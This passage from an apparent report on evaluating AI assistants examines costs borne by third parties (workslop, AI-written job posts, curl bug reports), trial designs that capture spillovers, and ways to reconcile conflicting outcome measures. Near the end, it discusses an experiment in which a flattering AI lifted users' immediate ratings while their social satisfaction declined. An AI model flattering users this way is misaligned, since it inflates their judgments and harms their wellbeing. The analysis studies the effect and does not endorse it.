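At work, the other person affected is often a colleague who has to use what the assistant produced. In September 2025, BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, worked with the Stanford Social Media Lab to survey American desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but is unhelpful or wrong. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, 40% had received some in the past month, and each case took an average of 1 hour 51 minutes to deal with. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or over $9 million a year for an employer with 10,000 workers.

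The two cost figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received such work, since 0.4 × 10,000 × $186 × 12 is about $8.9 million. They also leave out the time the senders saved. BetterUp reports that recipients spent about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work unaided. If the sender spent almost no time on the AI version, the employer lost about 20 minutes per case rather than 111, and the annual cost would be nearer $1.6 million.

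The survey has other weaknesses. Recipients had to guess that AI had written the work and estimate how long they spent on it. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, points out that the survey didn't ask about good AI work or about bad work that people produced without AI. About 10% of respondents also said that receiving workslop made colleagues seem more creative and capable, which suggests that some answered carelessly. BetterUp gives the sample as both 1,004 and 1,150 people, and it recommends its own platform as a remedy.

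The complaint that AI shifts work to recipients is credible. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described recipients having to check claims, cut through unnecessary text or redo the task. One objected to receiving documents labeled as AI-generated with a request to verify them. Recipients can save time by checking less, as reviewers at the software company with 802 developers apparently did, but then more errors may get through.

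Other people can lose time even when the user works faster on average. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows this with a standard model of one worker handling requests that arrive at random. If λ is the number of requests per minute and S is the time that each one takes, then

average wait = λ × average of S² ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × average of S))

Suppose a request arrives every 15 minutes on average and takes exactly 10 minutes. The average wait before the worker starts on it is 10 minutes. With AI, nine requests in ten take 5 minutes, but one in ten takes 50 minutes because an error has to be fixed. The average time per request falls to 9.5 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 25 minutes because everyone behind a long job has to wait for it to finish. Measuring only the worker's average time per request would show a small improvement.

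### Job posts and cover letters

Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, measured losses to job seekers in an experiment on an online job platform. They offered a randomly chosen group of new employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Employers who received the offer spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job than those who didn't, but they made no more hires. The researchers estimate that job seekers' losses per post were six times as large as the employers' time savings.

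*More, but Worse* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports on an experiment that covered 181,962 employers in June and July 2023. Job seekers sent 106,565 additional applications to employers in the group with AI. About 75% of the employers who were offered a draft accepted it.

The model was GPT-3.5, and a newer one might write more specific posts, but vague writing was only part of the problem. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* explains that a long, detailed post used to show that the employer was serious, because it took time to write. AI made long posts easy to write for employers who had little intention of hiring.

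Cover letters can also become less useful to employers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied programmers who applied for one-off jobs on Freelancer.com with a short proposal and a price, usually between $30 and $250. Before chatbots became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to complete the job. After chatbots spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

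Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written proposals, so employers had to judge workers by price and visible characteristics such as their reputation on the site.

| Group | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Ablest fifth of workers | Hired 19% less often |
| Least able fifth of workers | Hired 14% more often |
| Workers' total surplus | Down 4% |
| Employers' total surplus | Up by less than 1% |
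| Combined surplus | Down 1% |

Surplus here is what people gain from a deal beyond what they give up. Employers hired less able workers but paid lower wages, so their surplus stayed about the same.

These results come from a model, not from observed losses. Employers in the simulation can't replace cover letters with something else, such as a short test task, which would take time but restore some of the lost information. The simulation also leaves out any help AI gives workers with the job itself, so the 1% loss is not an estimate of AI's total effect on the market.

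Writing help doesn't have to make a job application less informative. In a trial with nearly half a million job seekers, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, found that it raised the chance of being hired by 8%, with no evidence that employers lost useful information about applicants. That tool improved résumés that people had already written, while the job-post tool wrote a complete draft from a sentence or two.

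### Bug reports on volunteers' desks

Volunteers maintain much of the free software that companies and websites depend on, and AI lets anyone send them a detailed bug report in minutes. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes how projects have responded to the increase in reports. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In the early years of curl's program to pay people who reported security flaws, its maintainers confirmed more than 15% of the reports they received. From 2025, according to Chiang, they confirmed fewer than 5%, which meant reading more than 20 reports for each real vulnerability, up from fewer than 7. They ended the payments on January 31, 2026.

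Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes in *ignore the slop* that AI-written vulnerability reports are now typically accurate, though too wordy, and that ignoring them would endanger curl's users. According to his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. Several people often report the same flaw, and few include a fix. A survey that measured only the reports' accuracy would miss the maintainers' growing workload.

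A repair to curl also benefits people outside the conversation, because it makes everyone who uses software containing curl safer, including people who have never heard of it. That benefit could easily outweigh the maintainers' lost time, but the maintainers still bear that loss. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey in which low-quality AI contributions affected large projects most, and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

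Chiang reports that by November 20, 2026, a website that tracks policies on AI contributions listed 221 projects, of which 24 banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others allowed AI under conditions such as disclosure or human review. A ban saves maintainers' time but also keeps out useful repairs. curl instead makes contributors do more of the work by requiring code changes to pass about 200 automatic checks before a person needs to look at them. Security reports are harder to screen this way because a person has to judge whether a flaw is dangerous.

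### Better stories that are more alike

Some effects on other people appear only when evaluators compare many users' work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among less creative writers. But those stories were also more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone, so someone who reads many of them gets less variety.

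Later experiments have had mixed results. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, also found that people using ChatGPT produced ideas that overlapped more. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people a mixture of AI ideas and earlier participants' ideas before asking for their own. When the mixture contained many AI ideas, the group's ideas became more varied, but individual ideas were no more creative.

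Denton and colleagues say evidence is mounting that AI makes ideas more alike, but the exception suggests that the effect depends on how people get their ideas. Many people who ask the same chatbot the same question may get similar answers, whereas AI ideas mixed with other people's can add something new. The 2024 results come from older models, so they don't show how much stories written with current assistants would resemble each other.

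### How user-level trials go wrong

A trial that randomly assigns the assistant to individuals can entirely miss its effects on other people if they are outside the trial, or mismeasure those effects if they are in the comparison group.

In a hypothetical large office, everyone sends one message like the manager's to five colleagues each day. Each person with the assistant saves 20 minutes, and each recipient of an AI-written message loses 6. The table shows each person's daily gain or loss in minutes.

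| Share of staff with the assistant | People with it | People without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Half | +5 | −15 | −5 |
| Everyone | −10 | – | −10 |

When half the staff have the assistant, each person receives an average of 2.5 AI-written messages a day and loses 15 minutes reading them. A trial would find that people with the assistant are 20 minutes better off than people without it. That difference is correct, but it excludes the 15 minutes because both groups lose them equally. The average person is 5 minutes worse off than before anyone had the assistant. Each person would still want the assistant, since it saves them 20 minutes whatever their colleagues do.

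When people compete, a trial can also count one group's loss as the other group's gain, as when a coached job seeker takes a job that an uncoached one would have gotten. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of a tool for writing cover letters, has this problem because its estimate of the effect on employers' callbacks combines the users' gain with any effect on competing applicants.

Other spillovers can make an assistant look less useful than it is. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), some authors in the comparison group may have benefited from co-authors who wrote with AI. Excluding authors who were linked to future AI users before the study period gave an estimated increase in output of 81% for 2025, while excluding those with such a link at any time gave 88%. The higher estimate is consistent with a benefit to authors in the comparison group, but it doesn't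 show how much they gained.

A trial can avoid most of this contamination by giving the assistant to very few people, but then it reveals little about widespread use. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) tested AI tools on an online shopping platform with up to 13 million people in a single experiment, but buyers in the groups with AI made up less than 3% of active shoppers. If AI steers shoppers toward the same few sellers, the harm to other sellers might become visible only when most shoppers use it.

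*Directional AI Advice* (2026) tested whether patients who prepared with a chatbot changed how their doctors treated other patients. It compared two groups of patients who had not used the chatbot, one whose doctors had seen chatbot users and one whose doctors had not, and found no detectable difference in the patients' outcomes.

### Randomizing teams and towns

If researchers give the assistant to whole teams and compare them with teams that don't have it, each team's total includes both the time senders save and the time recipients lose. In the office example, this would produce the correct figure of −10 minutes per person. The group has to be large enough to contain most of the people affected. A sales team may be large enough for internal messages but not for emails to customers, whom the researchers would have to survey separately. For job applications, the group should be a whole local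 labor market.

Assigning whole teams requires more people than assigning individuals because teammates' results tend to be correlated. With teams of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would take nearly 3,000 people (about 300 teams) in each study arm, compared with about 1,570 people if they were assigned individually.

A randomized saturation design can show who gains and who loses at intermediate levels of AI use, which comparing only full access with no access can't. Researchers first randomly assign each group a share of people to treat, then randomly choose who in the group gets the treatment (Liu and Shaikh, 2026, *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*). For example, one town might have no users, while others have 25%, 50% or 75%. Comparing non-users across towns shows how other people's use affects them, and comparing the averages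 of whole towns shows the total effect.

Bruno Crépon, one of the economists who tested Bob Emploi, had earlier used this design to study job counseling. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues varied the share of eligible young job seekers assigned to counseling from 0% to 100% across 235 French labor markets. After eight months, those assigned to counseling were more likely to have a stable job than those not assigned. But the gains faded and came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers without counseling, especially where jobs were scarce, so the program had very little net benefit.

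The same design would suit AI help with job applications, though it is harder to carry out now that people can get a chatbot for themselves. Researchers could still vary the share of people who receive free access, training or a specialized tool. This would measure the effect of the additional help, not of AI as a whole.

### Whose losses count

Adding up minutes treats everyone's time as equally valuable. The manager's message would break even if one minute of her time were worth one and a half minutes of a recipient's. That weight might be reasonable if she were a surgeon with patients waiting. Evaluators should choose such weights before they see the results, because choosing them afterward can make almost any assistant look good.

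Some losses to other people come with a matching gain. If a well-qualified applicant uses an assistant to describe her experience clearly and gets a job, the rival who would have had it loses, but she gains and the employer may too. When a job seeker spends an hour applying to an employer who never intended to hire, nobody gains from that hour. An evaluator should record both losses, but only the second is pure waste. Some people have no fair claim to what they lose, such as a landlord whose unlawful eviction fails because the tenant got good legal advice.

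A total can hide different effects on different groups. The 1% fall in Galdin and Silbert's simulation combines a larger loss for workers with a small gain for employers, and it does not show the shift from more able workers to less able ones. Someone who wants newcomers to get more chances might welcome part of that shift, but someone who wants employers to reward skill would not. Reporting the effect on each group lets readers judge the result by their own view of fairness.

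The maintainers of curl are a harder case, because a small number of people carry a burden that benefits a very large number. Simply adding up the benefits and burdens would probably favor more reports. But volunteers can quit, and then users would lose the repairs. An evaluator who counts the safer software as a benefit should also track whether the maintainers can keep up.

One response is to shift some of the burden back to the person who saves the time. In the MIT Sloan article, Wiles suggests charging employers ten cents or a dollar to use AI for a job post, which might deter those with no real interest in hiring.

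## What to do when outcome measures disagree

AI-written job posts look good if evaluators measure employers' time and bad if they measure applicants' time. Measures can also conflict when they describe the same person. Software designers encountered this problem long before chatbots, because they routinely record whether people complete a task, how long it takes them and how satisfied they are.

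### What usability studies found

In 1994 Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy reviewed 57 studies and found that users preferred the design they performed better with about three-quarters of the time. *First Rule of Usability? Don't Listen to Users* (Nielsen, 2001) reports a correlation of 0.44 between performance and preference across 113 pairwise comparisons of designs. Nielsen and Levy concluded that a designer who relied on users' opinions alone had a reasonably large chance of success, but that in many cases users preferred systems that were measurably worse for them (quoted in a mailing-list post, *"Usability Must Die"?*, Pittas, 2002).

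In 2000, Erik Frøkjær and his colleagues reported finding no correlation between effectiveness, speed and satisfaction in an experiment, and recommended measuring all three.

For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) asked the researchers behind 386 studies for their raw data and received usable data from 73.

| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
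| Effectiveness (such as few errors) and speed | 0.25 |
| Speed and satisfaction | 0.20 |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.16 means satisfaction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in effectiveness. The correlation was still positive in 86% of the studies. But users had trouble judging their own performance. In six studies that asked users how accurate they had been, the average correlation between their answers and their actual accuracy was only 0.22, which was not distinguishable from zero. Poor questionnaires may partly explain the weak correlations, since six of the 20 that researchers had written themselves fell below the usual minimum for consistency.

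*Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) found stronger relationships in data from 90 commercial usability tests, mostly of routine jobs such as filing an expense report. Satisfaction and completion had an average correlation of 0.51 when people gave a rating right after each task, and 0.24 when they rated the product once at the end of the test. The correlation was also higher across the average scores of whole tasks (0.68) than across individual attempts (0.42), because averaging removes much of the chance variation between people.

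Serious mistakes are possible even with the stronger figures. In *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, Sauro examined 19,576 task attempts and found that 14% of the people who failed gave the highest possible rating. He suspects that many of them, like the misled buyers in Liang and colleagues' shopping study, didn't know they had failed.

Results from studies of AI assistants vary even more. In *KnowSim* (2026), people took a mathematics test before and after working with an assistant, and those who rated the sessions higher tended to have learned less (a correlation of −0.27). *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), which compared voice assistants, reports a correlation of 0.87 between task progress and satisfaction.

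Two measures can correlate weakly across users and still favor the same assistant. Suppose a new version of an assistant raises everyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points and everyone's satisfaction by half a point. Both averages improve, even if successful users are no more satisfied than unsuccessful ones.

### Separating what is measured from how

Two measures can correlate because they capture the same thing or because researchers collected them in the same way. For example, someone in a good mood may give high ratings to every question on a form. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to tell these two explanations apart. Researchers measure at least two qualities, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table.

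One of their examples uses 1934 data on schoolchildren. Classmates rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same two qualities. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is.

| | Courtesy (classmates) | Honesty (classmates) | Courtesy (test) | Honesty (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy (classmates) | (0.82) | | | |
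| Honesty (classmates) | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy (test) | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty (test) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

If the measures were valid, the two measures of courtesy would correlate well, but their correlation is only 0.13. This correlation should at least be higher than those between different qualities measured by different methods, yet classmates' ratings of honesty correlate slightly better with the test's courtesy score (0.14). It should also be higher than the correlation between different qualities measured by the same method, which is 0.74 for classmates' ratings. The classmates were probably reporting how much they liked each child. Campbell and Fiske's remaining criterion is that the qualities relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, and checking this requires at least three qualities.

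The word-association test was very unreliable, which lowers its correlations with everything. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without random error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

For courtesy this gives 0.13 ÷ √(0.82 × 0.28), or 0.27. The same correction raises the classmates' 0.74 to 0.91. Noise explains some, but not most, of the disagreement about courtesy. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) update the method to correct for measurement error and add significance tests, which the original lacks.

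Ratings of AI assistants can have the same flaw as the classmates' ratings. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel read 150 conversations and rated each for satisfaction, tone, clarity, helpfulness and whether the user would return. The five ratings correlated with each other at 0.61 to 0.97, but none was convincingly related to whether the assistant had completed the task. All five together would therefore provide little more evidence than one.

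*Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) reports a much better pattern of correlations. Three automated graders scored three skills involved in working with AI. Scores for the same skill from different graders had an average correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 for different skills from the same grader and 0.06 when both differed. However, similar graders may make similar mistakes. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity.

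The full design is often impractical, because some qualities can be measured in only one way. Payroll records don't show whether people feel lonely, for example. *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Trochim) adds that reading the table takes judgment, so competent researchers can reach different conclusions. A difference between methods may also be informative. Asking people how satisfied they are with advice on the day they receive it and again a year later could count as two methods, but their answers may differ because the advice turned out badly.

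### Diagnosing a conflict

Evaluators should find out why the measures differ before deciding which one to believe. The table lists the likely causes, starting with the one that is usually easiest to check.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| One measure is too noisy | Calculate an interval for the gap between the two effects |
| The measures cover different people | Recalculate both for the people who have both |
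| They cover different times | Take both measures early and late |
| The assistant has swayed one of them | Repeat that measure with a source the assistant can't reach |
| They capture different goods | See whether the conflict survives the other checks |

Two outcome measures can appear to disagree only because their estimates are noisy. Suppose an assistant raises task success by 0.20 standard deviations (interval from 0.10 to 0.30) and wellbeing by 0.05 (interval from −0.10 to 0.20). Only the effect on success is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the effects differ. The difference between them is 0.15, and if the estimates are independent, its margin of error is √(0.10² + 0.15²), or 0.18, so the two effects could be equal. In the Penda trial, the panel saw better decisions, but treatment failures did not detectably fall. Failures were too rare for the trial to detect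 a modest improvement.

When one measure shows a benefit from AI assistance and another doesn't, the benefit may have gone to someone the second measure doesn't cover. For example, the Danish workers who reported saving time without earning more may have passed the gain to their employers.

Whoever describes an assistant to its users can also influence a measure. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), changes in people's impressions of a language model were closely related to whether it had met their expectations, with standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two questionnaires. The coefficients for its performance were −0.01 and 0.11, neither statistically significant. A developer might therefore improve an assistant's ratings by promising less. Evaluators who compare two assistants should introduce both in the same words.

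Measures sometimes disagree because they capture different things that people value. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) tested whether people gave lower ratings to sessions that cost more when the quality of the work was the same. Only one of six subjective measures reliably showed this. A high rating and a high cost can both accurately describe the same session.

We can try these checks on Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, in which users of the flattering AI felt better after each chat than users of the neutral AI but ended up less satisfied with their social lives. The gap in social satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations, with a rough interval of 0.05 to 0.35 given about 340 people per group. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it remains possible because the measure was exploratory. The conflict also can't easily be explained by the two measures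 coming from different people, since the same participants supplied both.

The measures might disagree because people rated the conversations immediately, while their social satisfaction reflected three weeks of use. The researchers could ask participants at the end what they thought of the early conversations. If participants no longer rated the flattering AI higher, the immediate ratings had captured a temporary lift.

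The assistant may also have influenced both measures. Participants rated the conversation just after the assistant had praised them, and it may have led them to judge their friends by a stricter standard. Asking the friends whether the participant had become more withdrawn or impatient would provide evidence that the assistant could not influence as directly. If the friends noticed no change, the remaining disagreement would be about what is good for the participant, and whether the assistant helped would depend on which account of a good life the evaluator had chosen.

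Based on current evidence, evaluators have good reason to discount the ratings people gave right after being flattered, but less reason to treat the decline in social satisfaction as proof that friendships deteriorated.

### One measure named in advance

Sometimes outcome measures still disagree after every check, and a developer still has to choose. Suppose 80% of assistant A's users reach their goal and 60% report no regret, while 70% of assistant B's users reach their goal and 75% report no regret. Suppose also that both assistants had similar users and that the differences are real.

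The simplest rule is to name one primary measure before the study begins. A wins if that measure is success, and B wins if it is absence of regret. Naming it in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever measure came out well. If the assistant has no effect and researchers test five independent measures at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant effect is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

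The rule doesn't make the chosen measure the right one. A developer who knows that its assistant is persuasive could name satisfaction in advance and follow the plan honestly. A single primary measure also gives no weight to harm that appears only in other measures. If A's success rate were one percentage point higher than B's but A's users had twice as much regret, A would still rank higher under the rule.

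### A weighted index

An index combines the measures. If success has weight w and absence of regret has the rest, then

A's score = 0.80w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 + 0.20w

B's score = 0.70w + 0.75(1 − w) = 0.75 − 0.05w

The scores are equal when 0.25w = 0.15, so A wins only if success carries more than 60% of the weight.

| Weight on success | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| 60% | 0.720 | 0.720 |
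| 70% | 0.740 | 0.715 |

The weight is easier to judge as an exchange rate. For every 100 users, A produces 10 more successes than B but also 15 more cases of regret. Choosing A therefore makes sense only if one more success outweighs 1.5 more cases of regret.

Someone who has already seen the results can choose weights that make either A or B win. A supporter of B could propose equal weights, a supporter of A could propose 70% for success, and both would sound reasonable. Evaluators can prevent this by setting the weights before they see the results, preferably after asking the people the assistant will affect. But those people may disagree. If 55% of users would put 70% of the weight on success and the other 45% would put 30% on it, the average weight is 52% and B wins, even though most users would be better off with A by their own standards.

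Which assistant wins can also depend on the units of each measure. Suppose an evaluator rescales each measure so that the worst assistant on the market scores 0 and the best scores 1. If success ranges from 50% to 90% and absence of regret from 55% to 80%, A now needs more than 71% of the weight on success to win, even though neither assistant has changed.

Equal weights are no more neutral than any other weights. Sauro and Kindlund gave equal weight to the components of their usability index, which they found were correlated (*A Method to Standardize Usability Metrics Into a Single Score*, 2005). Hornbæk and Law objected that the correlations in their more varied data were about half as strong, so a single score would lose important information. Even strong correlations would not show how much each component is worth to users. If an evaluator gave equal weight to task success and each of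 the five ratings in *GAUGE*, five-sixths of the index would come from ratings that reflect little more than whether the conversation seemed pleasant.

The 60% figure is also subject to sampling error. With 200 users per assistant, the true gap in success could be from about 2 to 18 percentage points. Even if the 15-point gap in regret were exact, the weight on success above which A ranks ahead could be as low as 45% or as high as 88%.

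### Comparing users pair by pair

Many trials of heart treatments count whichever bad event happens first, so a short hospital stay can count as much as a death. Stuart Pocock and other medical statisticians drew on such trials when they proposed the win ratio in 2012. Researchers using this method rank the outcomes by importance, then compare each patient in one group with each patient in the other. If death ranks highest, hospital stays matter only when death does not decide the comparison.

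The same method works for assistants. An evaluator pairs every user of A with every user of B. If only one of them succeeded, that person's assistant wins the pair. If both succeeded or both failed, the assistant whose user has no regret wins, and if that doesn't separate them either, the pair is a tie. Then

win ratio = pairs that A wins ÷ pairs that B wins

The result depends on how success and regret are correlated across users. For simplicity, suppose they are independent. A wins on success in 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% of pairs, and B wins in 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%. The other 62% tie and are compared on regret. Of those, A wins 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% and B wins 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%.

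| Outcome ranked first | A wins | B wins | Ties | Win ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 33.3% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 1.02 |
| Absence of regret | 28.2% | 37.7% | 34.1% | 0.75 |

The evaluator doesn't have to choose numerical weights, but the ranking of the measures affects the conclusion in much the same way. Ranking success first favors A very slightly, while ranking regret first clearly favors B, so evaluators need to choose the ranking before they see the results.

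The ratio can also exaggerate small differences because it leaves out ties. If A wins 2% of pairs, B wins 1% and the other 97% are tied, the win ratio is 2. Evaluators should report the ties too. When the most important outcome is rare, most pairs tie on it, and a minor outcome may decide the result. If the first outcome is a measurement such as income, a difference of one dollar can decide a pair before anyone considers regret, unless the evaluator sets a minimum difference that counts. With three assistants, the method can produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

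### Minimum standards

A minimum standard is a level that an assistant must reach whatever its other strengths. If at least 65% of users must report no regret, A fails regardless of its success rate. If the minimum is 55%, both assistants pass, and the evaluator needs another rule to choose between them.

The British government's website follows a related rule, explained in *why we care more about effectiveness than efficiency or satisfaction* (2017). If a feature stops even a few people from completing a form, their needs outweigh the convenience of the many who would like it. For example, some users complain that the site's forms don't move them automatically from one box to the next. The designers left this feature out because they knew of no way to make it work for everyone.

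An average can hide poor outcomes for some users. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, point out that models with similar overall scores can behave very differently for different groups of users. An evaluator could protect these groups by requiring each one to meet the standard, but small groups produce false alarms. If the true no-regret rate is 70% in each of 20 groups of 50 users, about four groups would fall below a 65% minimum by chance.

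A fixed minimum can also give almost identical assistants opposite results. An assistant with a true rate of 66% would fail the 65% standard about a third of the time in samples of 200. The right minimum also depends on what happens without the assistant. If only 50% of people who decide alone are free of regret, A's 60% is an improvement, and rejecting A could leave people worse off. Evaluators can avoid this problem by requiring that the assistant do no worse than the comparison group, within a margin chosen in advance, but they still have to decide how much harm that margin may allow.

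### Reporting everything without a total

Evaluators can also publish each measure separately and let others weigh them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* supports keeping them separate. It distinguishes between an assistant repeatedly endorsing what users think, users asking for advice more often, and users becoming less satisfied with their relationships. The first describes the assistant's behavior, the second describes how people use it, and only the third is an outcome for the user. The paper argues that such measures can inform one another but "are not interchangeable", and that no single score can resolve every question about a user's interests.

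Reporting each measure separately keeps a fall in one from being hidden in a total, but the developer still has to choose which version to release. Without an agreed rule, the developer can publish every figure and still advertise the flattering ones, and readers with little time may look only at whichever comes first. Separate reporting settles the choice only when one version is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

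An evaluator can use a rule and still publish the separate results. They could announce the rule before the study, then report all four percentages for A and B, their margins of error and the 60% weight at which the choice changes. A user who would accept a two-point higher chance of regret for a one-point higher chance of success could then see that B is the better choice for people in general only under priorities that differ from their own.
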